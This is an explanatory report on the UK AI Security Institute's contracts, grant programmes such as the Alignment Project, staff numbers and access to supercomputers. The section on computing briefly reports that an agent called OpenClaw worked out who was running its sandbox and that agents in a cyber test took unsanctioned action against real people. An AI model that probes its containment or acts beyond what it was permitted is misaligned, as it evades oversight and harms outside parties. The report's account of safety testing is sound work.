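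The other £5 million contract is with Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation that beat 17 other bidders. It supports the institute's research and testing on how well models can carry out cyber attacks and act without human help. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) gives an initial estimate of £2.5 million, half the final value, and does not explain the difference.

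Much less is known about the £4.9 million contract with Amber Labs. DSIT's *AISI RU Strategy Services* (2025) describes the work only as "Research Unit Strategy Services", which could mean anything from management advice to technical work.

In the fourth contract, DSIT hired the company Smarter Society in October 2024 to run a fund for buying "external evaluations", which are programs written by outsiders that check models for dangerous capabilities (DSIT 2025). The institute wanted far more of these tests than it had. The contract was worth £2.3 million and lasted just over five months. That is a lot for administration alone, so the £2.3 million probably includes payments to the people who wrote the tests.

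One of the smaller contracts supports the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The institute hosts the report's secretariat, and DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) explains that the institute needed an outside organisation to hire and pay the writers. Stotles' *International Resource*, a page on a website that tracks public contracts, lists the supplier as Mila, a research institute in Quebec. DSIT also commissioned work on how to monitor AI risks in critical national infrastructure (DSIT, 2026), which went to RAND Europe according to Stotles' *CNI Monitoring*. Stotles' *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* lists the law firm Dentons as the supplier of legal services.

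Two other contracts were for model security. DSIT (2024) hired Faculty, a British AI company, to map the safeguards of commercial AI systems and the ways attackers might get round them. DSIT's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* concerns "red teaming", in which experts try to make a model misbehave. DSIT gave that work to Turing Innovations without a competition, saying no other supplier could do it.

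| Supplier | Work | Value | Date of award | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | Recruiting study participants | £5.0m | 21 August 2025 | DSIT |
| Rethink Priorities UK | Research and tests on cyber and autonomous capabilities | £5.0m | 1 July 2025 | DSIT |
| Amber Labs | "Research Unit Strategy Services" | £4.9m | 3 February 2025 | DSIT |
| Smarter Society | Running a fund for outside tests | £2.3m | 21 October 2024 | DSIT |
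| Dentons | Legal services | £1.0m | No date found | Stotles |
| Mila | International AI Safety Report | £720,000 | Notice of April 2025 | Stotles |
| RAND Europe | Monitoring risks to infrastructure | £348,959 | 19 December 2025 | DSIT |
| Faculty | Mapping the safeguards of commercial models | £298,630 | 16 October 2024 | DSIT |
| Turing Innovations | Red teaming | £160,750 | 12 March 2024 | DSIT |

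These contracts are worth about £19.7 million over their whole terms, not per year. DSIT can change a contract's value after awarding it. For example, a cyber testing contract rose from £195,434 when it was awarded in January 2024 to £293,151 by April, according to Contracts Finder (2024), the government's contracts database.

The list is also incomplete. In June 2026 DSIT awarded Avella Security a short contract for security and programme support at the institute, but the contract summary does not include the contract's value (DSIT, 2026).

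The contracts in the table from the financial year 2025-26 total about £11.1 million. Even if DSIT paid all of that within the year, about £20 million to £38 million would remain for grants, computing and everything else after subtracting pay, as estimated above.

### The two smaller grant programmes

The institute announced its Systemic AI Safety Grants at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Until then it had concentrated on AI models. The UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* explains that the risks also depend on the systems and infrastructure in which people use AI, such as hospitals or financial markets. Applications were open for six weeks and closed on 26 November 2024, according to *Systemic AI Safety Grants scheme* (2024), a notice on a business advice website.

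The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that the institute made 20 awards of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total. Granted AI, a website that lists grants, also puts the first allocation at £4 million, out of £8.5 million for the whole programme. It is unclear whether the institute ever awarded the other £4.5 million.

The £5 million Challenge Fund followed on 5 March 2025. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* calls it the first grant fund created under the AI Security Institute; the earlier systemic grants began under the institute's old name. The fund was for research on preventing the misuse of AI, protecting critical systems and keeping AI under human oversight. Universities and non-profits anywhere in the world could apply.

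Each project could receive between £50,000 and £200,000, according to the AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund*, so £5 million would pay for 25 projects at the maximum and 100 at the minimum. No count of the awards appears to have been published. The closing date was 1 August 2025 (DSIT, 2025). The institute normally paid only after a project had finished and it had approved the final report, so it probably paid much of the money well after the announcement.

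### How the Alignment Project grew from £15 million to £27 million

The Alignment Project is much larger than the other two programmes, and the institute does not pay for all of it. The project funds research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The institute launched it on 30 July 2025 as a fund of "over £15 million" (AI Security Institute, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). Nine partners supported it at launch, including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Canadian AI Safety Institute and two UK public funding bodies, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

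In February 2026 six more organisations joined, among them OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian government's AI safety institute. The AI Security Institute and the new partners announced another £12 million, which raised the total to £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the increase ($7.5 million in its own announcement). There is no published split of the remaining £6.4 million or so between Microsoft and the other funders.

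The institute announced the first 60 grants at the same time. It had shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The successful projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Bengio, who sits on the project's advisory board. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and if the whole £27 million went to these 60 grants, the average was about £450,000.

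### How much of the £27 million is public money?

The public funders are the institute, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA and the Canadian and Australian institutes. The technology companies are OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and AWS. Most of the others are charities, philanthropic funds or investors, such as Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures. Only OpenAI's contribution has a published amount, £5.6 million, which is about 21% of the £27 million total. The cost to the British taxpayer is therefore unknown, and the total overstates the institute's own spending because it includes other funders' money.

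The institute may never handle some of the money. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that is also one of the funders, administers OpenAI's grant, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The "more than £15 million in grants" that the institute mentions on its main website may be the Alignment Project's launch total, which includes other funders' money.

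The £15 million total is harder to interpret because it may include computing credits. These are vouchers for time on a company's computers, and they cost the company less than its normal price. Greenberg's *UK AI Security Institute Launches New £15M Project* reported at the launch that the support included up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* names AWS as the provider. If the £15 million included these credits, the fund may have had only about £10 million in cash when it opened.

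### Should a tester take money from the companies it tests?

OpenAI and Anthropic both help pay for the Alignment Project, and the institute tests both companies' models. It could therefore soften or delay an unwelcome finding to keep a donor, though there is no public evidence that it has. In December 2025, five months after Anthropic joined the project, Beaumont wrote that tests with OpenAI and Anthropic had found dozens of vulnerabilities.

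The companies' contributions also go to outside researchers, so the institute does not rely on them to pay its own staff. OpenAI's one-off £5.6 million is small compared with the institute's budget of £60 million a year. The institute also depends on these companies for early access to their models, which probably gives them more influence over it than their contributions do. But the contributions add to its dependence on them, because without the extra £12 million it would have had to fund fewer projects or make smaller awards.

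OpenAI has responded to the part of the concern about how projects are chosen, saying its money would not "influence the existing process" and would only allow the fund to support more projects. However, the institute's application guidance allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria before the final decision. A panel makes the final assessment, and it is independent of the "research sponsors", the experts who help applicants improve their proposals. It is not known whether Anthropic or any other company scored applications.

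These safeguards concern who gets a grant. There is no public evidence of a rule separating the institute's fundraising from its testing of the same companies.

In Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the investment but warned that depending too much on foreign technology companies could give them undue influence over British data. Boost has a commercial interest, since Civo competes with Amazon and Microsoft.

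A more direct conflict of interest has come up at ARIA, one of the Alignment Project's other funders. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, took a lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to keep his ARIA post. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a September letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), and asked what safeguards were in place. Her questions were about ARIA and did not mention the Alignment Project.

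### The second round that did not open

When the institute announced the first grants in February 2026, it said that applications for a second round would open that summer. In March its *Our priority research areas* still gave summer 2026 as the expected date. By mid-August the institute had changed the notice on the project's website to say that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. There is no sign that a second round opened later in the year.

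The institute did not give a reason, but a shortage of money is plausible. In February the government described the £27 million as "available" for research, which suggested that some might be left for later applicants. According to the website in August, the institute and its partners awarded over £27 million in the first round alone. They also pay most grants monthly in arrears, so the institute would pay much of its share of the first round in 2026-27, when its research budget fell from £69 million to £60 million.

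The extra £120 million announced in October 2026 could pay for another round of grants, though HM Treasury did not mention them when it said what the money was for.

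## How did the staff grow, and how are they counted?

By mid-2026 the institute had more than 100 researchers and engineers. Three years earlier, the whole ministry had one AI researcher. Almost all public headcounts cover only these technical staff and leave out the policy, operations and strategy teams. No published count of all staff has been found.

### From one researcher to more than 30

When Hogarth became chair in June 2023, Nitarshan Rajkumar was the only AI researcher among DSIT's roughly 1,500 civil servants. He had paused his PhD that April to join the ministry and had three years of experience in the field, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 12 September Hogarth told the Lords committee that he had ten researchers. A few days earlier, the Taskforce had announced plans to grow the team "by another order of magnitude", which from ten people would mean about 100.

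In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) counted 23 technical researchers on 5 February and set a target of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The team had grown to over 30 by 20 May, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Neither figure includes the civil servants who ran the organisation.

The 23 were almost certainly the whole team, although a later summary on the AI Security Institute's website describes them as "23 new researchers" who had joined since October 2023. If they had come on top of the ten from September, the team would already have had more than 30 people in February and would hardly have grown before May. But Hogarth also reported that the team's combined experience rose by only 18 years between November and January. If all 23 had been new, they would have averaged less than a year of experience each, or not much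 more after allowing for the two senior people who left around that time.

### Why years of experience are not a headcount

In its first months, the Taskforce preferred to measure itself by its researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI. It reported that this total rose from 3 years in June 2023 to over 50 in September and 150 at the end of October. The total reached 168 in January 2024. Hogarth called combined experience the institute's "core KPI", or main performance measure.

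Total years of experience do not show how many people work somewhere, because five people with ten years each and 25 people with two years each both come to 50 years. The total also rises without any hiring, since a team of 23 gains 23 years for each year it stays together. One very senior recruit can raise it more than several junior ones. It also does not show how much of their time people give. Yarin Gal, the first research director, kept his post as an associate professor at Oxford, but the Taskforce did not explain whether it counted his experience in full.

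The claim in October 2023 that the Taskforce had "tripled the capacity" of its research team in seven weeks most likely refers to experience, not the number of researchers. The team's combined experience rose from 50 to 150 years, which is exactly triple. Tripling the ten researchers of September would have given 30, but more than three months after the claim, Hogarth reported only 23.

The measure suited Hogarth's purpose of showing that experienced researchers would work for the government. If the totals and headcounts cover the same people, the average researcher had about five years of experience in September 2023 and about seven by early 2024.

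### More than 100 technical staff, or 100 employees?

No staff count has been found for the next year and a half. *Our First Year*, a November 2024 review of the institute's work by its director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, does not give one. It is therefore unclear whether the institute met its target of 50 to 60 researchers that year.

The next figure, "over 100 technical staff", comes from an archived copy of the AI Security Institute's homepage that features work from December 2025. The institute's *About* page gave the same number in June 2026, as did its Alignment Project website in August. The team had just over 30 people in May 2024, so it grew by about three or four a month, depending on when it passed 100. The Taskforce had grown by nearly three a month between June 2023 and February 2024, so the pace was fairly steady. At that pace, the institute would have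 had about 50 researchers at the end of 2024, at the bottom of its target range.

In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute had "roughly 100 employees" in all. The institute lists 100 or more technical staff, with its policy, operations and strategy teams listed separately, so the two figures can't both be right if they count the same kind of people.

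The newspaper seems to have meant the whole organisation, because it described the employees as coming from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The institute mentions the national security community when describing the backgrounds of its policy and operations teams, but not those of its technical staff. The newspaper most likely took the institute's number for technical staff and applied it to everyone.

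The institute may also be counting people it does not employ, such as researchers on loan from universities or working under contract. If 30 or 40 of the 100 were not employees, the institute could have had about 100 employees of all kinds. But there is no evidence that it counted so many outsiders, and its figure is more specific and appears in several places over several months.

The institute's website is not always reliable, though. In March 2026 its blog still had an introduction with "over 30 technical staff", a number the institute first reported in May 2024. Probably nobody had updated the text.

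| Date | Figure | Who is counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | Frontier AI researchers employed by DSIT | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| September 2023 | 10 | AI researchers in the Taskforce | Hogarth's evidence to the Lords committee |
| February 2024 | 23 | Technical researchers | Hogarth |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | Technical researchers | AI Security Institute |
| December 2025 or later | Over 100 | Technical staff | AI Security Institute |
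| May 2026 | Roughly 100 | All employees, but probably only technical staff | The New York Times |
| June 2026 | Over 100 | Technical staff, with other teams listed separately | AI Security Institute |
| August 2026 | Over 100 | Technical staff | Alignment Project website |

The wording changed from "researchers" in 2024 to "staff" in later figures. If the institute began counting engineers or technical managers it had previously left out, some of the growth comes from the new definition. The 2024 job adverts were for both engineers and scientists, so the effect is probably small.

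### The missing total

The total number of staff is probably well above 100. It would be at least 150 if there were one policy or operations employee for every two technical staff, and at least 200 if there were equal numbers of each. These ratios are only illustrations, and the estimate of the pay bill uses the second.

Departmental workforce data do not show how many people work at the institute. Ministries publish monthly staff counts, but these include the institute's staff only in the ministry's total. The reorganisation of July 2026 makes the institute's size harder to work out. The AI Security Institute's GOV.UK page now lists it as part of the Cabinet Office. When its staff move to the Cabinet Office's payroll, they will be counted with everyone else who transfers from DSIT's work on AI. A rise in the Cabinet Office's numbers would therefore not show the size of the institute.

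In July 2024 an MP asked ministers how many people worked at the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, another unit inside DSIT, which builds AI tools for public services. Clark (2024), in *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*, answered that it had the equivalent of 43 full-time staff and an agreed size of 70. No similar answer about the institute has been found.

Clark's answer was in full-time equivalents, which count two people who each work half the week as one. The difference from a headcount matters for an organisation with part-time academics and shared posts. Jade Leung began splitting her time between Downing Street and the institute when she became the Prime Minister's AI adviser, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), a government news story. She would still count as one person in a headcount, but perhaps as only half a post in full-time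 equivalents. The institute has not said which method it uses for its 100 technical staff.

No staff figure or hiring target has been found from after the October 2026 Budget. The Straits Times reported the extra £120 million without mentioning new posts.

### How a ministry hired AI researchers

In an October 2023 progress report for the Frontier AI Taskforce, Hogarth called recruitment the Taskforce's hardest challenge and wrote, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." He offered researchers work on risks in the public interest, access to companies' unreleased models, and a promise of enough computing power to study them. Well-known recruits then helped to attract others. In July 2023, a candidate had told Hogarth that the Taskforce might never get someone like Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Irving joined as a research director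 seven months later, and Hogarth used Irving's name and those of his colleagues to advertise the vacancies.

Pay at the institute is far above normal civil service levels. The New York Times reported that staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year. That is more than twice the salary of a Grade 7 civil servant in London, who might lead a small policy team and earns roughly £60,000. Junior researchers at the institute earn much less than the maximum. Without an exception to normal pay rules, the institute would have had to offer experienced machine learning engineers the salary of a mid-ranking policy official.

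Recruitment rules also favour technical applicants. The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Applicants for other jobs must meet the normal civil service requirements, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship, settled status under the EU scheme or indefinite leave to remain in the UK. Xander Davies, an American who leads the team that tries to break through models' safeguards, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard.

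The Taskforce promised to hire at "start-up speed", and it assembled its first team in 11 weeks. No published figure shows how long the institute takes to fill a post. Its interviews follow civil service requirements, but applicants do not have to use the STAR format (situation, task, action, result) common in government. This makes the process more familiar to people from industry, though not necessarily faster.

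The institute also brought in experts on secondment, including the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project in 2023. Secondments suit academics and people who do not want to leave their field for long. Agreements in spring 2024 allowed staff to move between the institute and its counterparts in the United States and Canada. Nobody appears to have published how many people moved under these agreements, or whether the institute includes secondees in its staff count.

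### The San Francisco office

On 20 May 2024 the AI Security Institute announced that it would open an office in San Francisco. In its progress report that day, the institute said it wanted to recruit people on both sides of the Atlantic and work more closely with the US government's AI safety institute. The office would also put its staff near many of the leading AI companies and independent researchers.

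An American office could help the institute hire people who would not move to London. It would not remove the difference in pay, since £145,000 is about $195,000 and the institute would be recruiting in the city where AI companies compete hardest for the same researchers. In May 2024 the institute had not yet advertised any of the San Francisco jobs. No count of staff there has been found, and it is unclear whether the office was still in use in 2026.

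### What makes it hard to grow

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to staffing the institute. The New York Times reports that many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. A package worth $2 million a year would be about ten times the institute's maximum salary. This comparison is rough because such offers often include shares and can cover several years, but even $500,000 a year would be more than double the maximum.

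Joining can also mean giving up shares. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he took the job, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in early 2023 and was approaching $900 billion by May 2026. He called the decision "expensive". Few recruits will have owned as much, but people from AI companies often hold some shares, and DSIT's policy on conflicts of interest applied to all Taskforce appointments.

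Security vetting limits whom the AI Security Institute can employ on some of its most sensitive work. According to its careers page, the two lower levels of vetting, a Counter Terrorism Check and Security Clearance, usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK. Developed Vetting, for the most secret material, usually requires ten. The institute can sponsor a visa for a researcher from California, but that person would normally have to live in the UK for two years before taking a post that requires even the lower levels. Not every job requires vetting, and the institute has not published the share that does. The restriction probably matters most in work on weapons and cyber attacks, where the institute cooperates with the national security agencies.

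The pool of specialists is small as well. Wallich, who manages an AI safety fellowship at the Constellation Institute, argues in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that public institutions add safety staff more slowly than companies expand their AI research. He gives no numbers, and he has a reason to stress the shortage because his fellowship exists to ease it. The institute grew from 30 to over 100 technical staff, which shows that a government can expand a small team quickly, but companies have been growing too.

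### Who has left

No turnover figure for the institute has been found. All the counts above are net, so they don't show how many people joined or left. If a fifth of the technical staff left each year, a team of 100 would have to hire 20 people a year to stay the same size. Some staff told The New York Times that their time in government was a "tour of duty", which suggests they don't intend to stay for a whole career.

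The publicly known departures are of senior people, and none of those found was a move to an AI company. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who had helped set up the Taskforce, returned to university work and advocacy after six months. Hogarth announced Krueger's departure in February 2024 and said that Rumman Chowdhury would no longer be a research director, a post the Taskforce had announced only the previous October. She was partly going back to her other projects, and she and the institute planned to work together in other ways.

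Leung, who had joined from OpenAI in October 2023 and helped build the institute's research teams, was a bigger loss. At the end of September 2026 she stepped back from her full-time posts as chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser. The Cabinet Office said she did so for personal reasons. She became the institute's vice-chair, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. The Cabinet Office promised a new adviser for the Prime Minister but did not name a new chief technology officer.

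These cases are a poor guide to how many researchers leave for industry, because the government has no reason to announce an engineer's resignation. Staff who leave are subject to the business appointment rules, which let the government attach conditions to a former official's new job and, in some cases, make the person wait before starting. The rules protect against conflicts of interest, but they may also put off applicants who expect to return to a company after a year or two.

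The institute has changed directors several times. Ollie Ilott came from Downing Street to lead the Taskforce in 2023 and was still director in November 2024. Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of GCHQ, had replaced him by December 2025, and by June 2026 the institute was calling Beaumont its interim director. Henry de Zoete was director by 7 September 2026, when the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to him. By the end of November he shared the title with Nate Burnikell, and both signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

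That makes four directors in a little over three years. Hogarth has been chair throughout and Irving was still chief scientist in June 2026, so the scientific leadership was more stable than the administrative one. There is no direct evidence that the changes slowed recruitment. The committee's letter shows some strain in the summer of 2026. MPs asked in July to meet the institute, but it did not reply until September, when it offered a date they couldn't make. The delay came during the reorganisation of government and a change of director, but the reason is not known.

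### What 50 more researchers would cost

The £120 million from the October Budget could ease the shortage of money if the institute uses it to hire. Employing a researcher costs more than the salary because the employer also pays pension contributions and National Insurance, a tax on wages. The civil service contributes about 29% of salary to most employees' pensions, and employer's National Insurance is 15% of salary above £5,000 a year. The table shows the total cost at the institute's maximum salary of £145,000 and at an assumed average of £100,000.

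| | Assumed average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | £100,000 | £145,000 |
| Pension contribution (28.97%) | £28,970 | £42,007 |
| Employer's National Insurance | £14,250 | £21,000 |
| Cost of one researcher | £143,220 | £208,007 |
| Cost of 50 researchers | £7.2m | £10.4m |

Pension and tax add about 43% to the salary, slightly more than the 40% used earlier to estimate the whole pay bill. The true cost is lower if part of the salary is an allowance that does not count towards the pension. Including recruitment, visas and the computing each researcher uses would raise it.

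Fifty more researchers would cost between 12% and 17% of the institute's planned £60 million a year. If the £120 million is spread over three years, they would cost between 18% and 26% of the extra £40 million a year. Finding the researchers may be harder than paying them. At its past growth of three or four technical staff a month, the institute would need between 12 and 17 months to add 50, so it would pay many of them for only part of the first year.

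## What computing power can the institute use?

The institute can use the government's shared AI supercomputers, chiefly Isambard-AI in Bristol. It probably also rents computers from commercial cloud companies. In 2023 ministers promised it priority on the supercomputers, and in 2025 they promised it reserved capacity, but DSIT did not say how much. The institute says on its website that this computing is worth more than £1.5 billion, which appears to be the planned cost of national facilities that many other people use. Much of the institute's testing doesn't need a supercomputer.

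### What the institute needs computers for

When the institute tests a company's latest model, the model usually stays on the company's computers. The institute sends it tasks over the internet, and the company's chips do most of the computing. For a simple question-and-answer test, the institute needs little more than an account with the company.

The institute also needs somewhere to test AI agents, which can run programs and take many steps by themselves. It runs them in a "sandbox", a sealed-off set of ordinary servers where an agent can attempt a cyber attack, for example, without harming anyone. Keeping a sandbox sealed is difficult. In April 2026 the institute described on its blog how an agent called OpenClaw, working inside a sandbox, had identified the organisation running it despite the institute's initial countermeasures. Later that year the institute disclosed that agents in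 a cyber test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. In October it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

The institute can also run "open-weight" models itself, because their developers let anyone download the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. In July 2026 the institute and its US counterpart assessed the cyber abilities of one such model, Kimi K3. Such tests do not always require the institute to have its own chips, because hosting companies sell access to many open-weight models.

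Holding the weights matters more for two other kinds of research, fine-tuning and interpretability. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. In October 2026 the institute reported that filtering training data could make biological models safer, but that fine-tuning might undo the protection. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model while it works. The Frontier AI Taskforce gave large interpretability experiments as its example of why a government team needed serious computing power, and complained of a "compute divide" between researchers in industry and those in universities and the public sector.

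| Work | Where the model runs | What the institute needs |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a company's closed model | The company's computers | Access to the model, and servers for a sandbox if it is an agent |
| Testing an open-weight model | The institute's or a hosting company's computers | A few powerful chips, or paid access |
| Fine-tuning an open-weight model | Computers the institute controls | A few chips for a small model, many for a large one |
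| Large experiments on a model's internals, or training a model from scratch | Computers the institute controls | A supercomputer or a large rented cluster |

The government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (DSIT, 2025) describes dedicated supercomputers as necessary for training models, because the chips have to work closely together. It describes the cloud as particularly suitable for running finished models, which is most of what testing a model involves.

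### What a test costs

AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of an English word long. An agent can process millions of tokens because it rereads much of its earlier work at each step.

In early 2026 the AI Security Institute published costs from cyber tests it had studied with Irregular, a security company. Each attempt at a task could use up to 50 million tokens. The average cost was about $10 per attempt, and every attempt cost less than $60.

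If a model attempts each of a test's 30 tasks ten times, the 300 attempts would cost about $3,000, or roughly £2,200. That is less than the cost of employing a researcher on £100,000 a year for a week. Running the same test on 30 models would cost about £67,000, or a thousandth of the institute's original £66 million budget for 2025-26. The institute almost certainly spends much more than this, because it tests for many other dangers and researchers have to run a test repeatedly while they develop it.

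Costs can also rise quickly for hard tasks. The institute found that each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If a model succeeded in 30% of attempts at 50 million tokens and gained five points with each doubling, it would reach 45% after three doublings, at 400 million tokens. If costs rose in proportion to the token limit, an average attempt would then cost $80 and the whole test $24,000.

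A tester that cannot run long attempts may therefore underestimate a dangerous model. In a later study, the AI Security Institute ran agents at a range of token limits and found that the limit affected how capable they appeared and how fast AI seemed to be advancing. Stopping an attempt too early can cut off the step that would have solved the task. The institute has since released a free tool, optstop, which runs a test until the result is precise enough.

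### Isambard-AI and the AI Research Resource

Isambard-AI is the larger of the two supercomputers that make up the AI Research Resource (AIRR). The University of Bristol runs it and DSIT funded it. *Technology Secretary announces investment boost*, a government press release of November 2023, put the investment at £225 million. The machine has 5,444 Nvidia H100 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that runs most AI models, according to *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), a government call for research proposals. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* reports that Isambard-AI ranked 11th in the world in November 2025.

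Official figures for its speed use two different measures. The 2023 press release promised over 200 petaflops, or 200 quadrillion calculations a second. In 2025 DSIT gave the whole AIRR's capacity as 21 "AI exaFLOPS", or 21 quintillion calculations a second, about a hundred times as many. Most of the difference comes from the type of calculation. Supercomputer rankings use very precise arithmetic, while AI models can work with less precise numbers, which the same chips process much faster.

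The other machine is Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, which began with just over 1,000 Intel chips. The two machines formed the £300 million first phase of the AIRR. DSIT expected to have invested about £350 million in them by 2030, according to its *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*.

Researchers apply for time on Isambard-AI in GPU-hours, each equal to one chip running for one hour. If all 5,444 chips ran without a break, the machine would supply about 47.7 million GPU-hours a year. Under the *AIRR compute opportunity* from UKRI, the national research funding agency, a project can request between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours but gets no cash. Companies backed by the government's Sovereign AI Unit can receive up to 1 million GPU-hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. The table compares these amounts with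 a year's capacity.

| User | GPU-hours | Equivalent in chips running all year | Share of one year's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest UKRI project | 50,000 | 6 | 0.1% |
| Largest UKRI project | 1,400,000 | 160 | 2.9% |
| Company backed by the Sovereign AI Unit, at most | 1,000,000 | 114 | 2.1% |
| AI Security Institute | No figure in DSIT's plan | | |

In its 2025 plan, DSIT gave the institute and the Sovereign AI Unit dedicated capacity and left each to decide how to use it, so the institute doesn't have to compete for time. Everyone else has to apply, either through a general route open to universities, companies and public bodies, or through calls for research on national priorities such as nuclear fusion and new materials.

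### Plans promised, shelved and revived

The March 2023 Budget included £900 million for computing, of which £100 million was initially for the AI Research Resource (AIRR). On 1 November 2023, the government tripled the AIRR's funding to £300 million and promised the Taskforce priority access to it. UKRI made the same promise that day in *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*. The next day, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology extended the promise to the new institute.

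The promise was of little use at first, because the main machine did not exist yet. The government planned to have Isambard-AI running from summer 2024, but the full machine did not launch until July 2025. Some researchers began using the AIRR's new chips about six months earlier, under an early access scheme. For most of its first year, the institute would have had to use Dawn or find computing power elsewhere.

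Three weeks after the November announcement, the Chancellor added £500 million over two years to expand the AIRR. DSIT's *Science, Innovation and Technology backed in Chancellor’s 2023 Autumn Statement* (2023) presents this as help for scientists and start-ups and does not mention the institute. A larger AIRR would still have benefited the institute, which had priority on its computing power.

The Labour government elected in July 2024 dropped the £500 million within weeks, along with £800 million for an exascale supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh. The machine was to make at least a quintillion precise calculations a second, and the university had already spent £31 million on a building for it. In BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*, DSIT said the previous government had promised the £1.3 billion but never allocated it in the ministry's budget. Peter Kyle,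 then technology secretary, later told MPs that the Edinburgh project "did not exist in the first place", according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024).

The Conservatives disputed this. Andrew Griffith, the shadow technology secretary, said officials had expected DSIT to underspend its budget that year. Even if they were right, one year's underspend would not have paid for an £800 million computer that takes several years to build. Kyle's explanation fits the usual budget process better, though his predecessors had announced the money as if it were settled.

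The institute kept all the computers it was already using after the decision. The first £300 million for the AIRR was safe, The Herald reported, so work on Isambard-AI continued. But the institute lost the prospect of more capacity later, at a time when its tests were about to need much more.

The government reversed course in 2025. In January it promised to expand the AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030, and in June the spending review included up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer at Edinburgh. In July, DSIT's roadmap set a target of 420 AI exaFLOPS for the AIRR by 2030, up from 21, at a cost of more than £1 billion. DSIT described the AIRR expansion and the Edinburgh supercomputer together as "up to £2 billion" for computing. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes a different sum of more than £2 billion, which the spending review provided for the government's whole AI action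 plan. Both sums include the AIRR expansion, so adding them would count it twice.

The main change for the institute was the move from priority access to dedicated capacity. A user with priority is near the front of the queue, but may still have to wait for a long job to finish or for other users with priority. Dedicated capacity is available whenever the institute needs it. However, DSIT kept the option of using the AIRR for emergencies such as public health threats and security crises, which could give the institute more time on the machines or less.

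The Edinburgh machine is less relevant to the institute. It will replace ARCHER2, an older machine for scientific modelling and simulation, but it will also be able to run AI. DSIT's promise of dedicated capacity is in the roadmap's section on the AIRR, so it is unclear whether the institute will have any special claim on the Edinburgh machine.

Even a twentyfold expansion may leave the institute further behind the companies it tests. In the same roadmap, DSIT expects demand for frontier AI computing to grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade. It also notes that the big cloud companies committed more than $300 billion to computing infrastructure in 2025. The institute does not need to match that, because testing a model takes far less computing than training one. But it will probably find the largest open-weight models harder to run and fine-tune.

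In late 2026, much of the expansion had yet to happen. DSIT planned to increase spending on the AIRR gradually, to more than £300 million in 2029, and to open the Edinburgh machine in 2027. In *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report published in January, DSIT set aside up to £250 million to rent cloud capacity for the AIRR and promised to make the Cambridge supercomputer six times as powerful by spring 2026.

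It is unclear whether Cambridge met that deadline. *AI Research Resource* (2026), a log of changes to the government's web page on the AIRR, shows that in August 2026 the page still described access through Isambard-AI and Dawn. The government had just added the chip company AMD to the list of partners, a change that may be connected to the Cambridge expansion.

The government reorganisation that July may also affect the institute's access to computing power. It put science and the institute under different ministries, so the institute may now depend on another ministry to keep DSIT's promise.

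### What "over £1.5 billion of compute" means

The AI Security Institute says on its website that it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing "in the UK’s AI Research Resource and exascale supercomputing programme". This figure appears in the same list as the institute's £66 million of annual funding, but it describes facilities shared with other users, not money the institute can spend.

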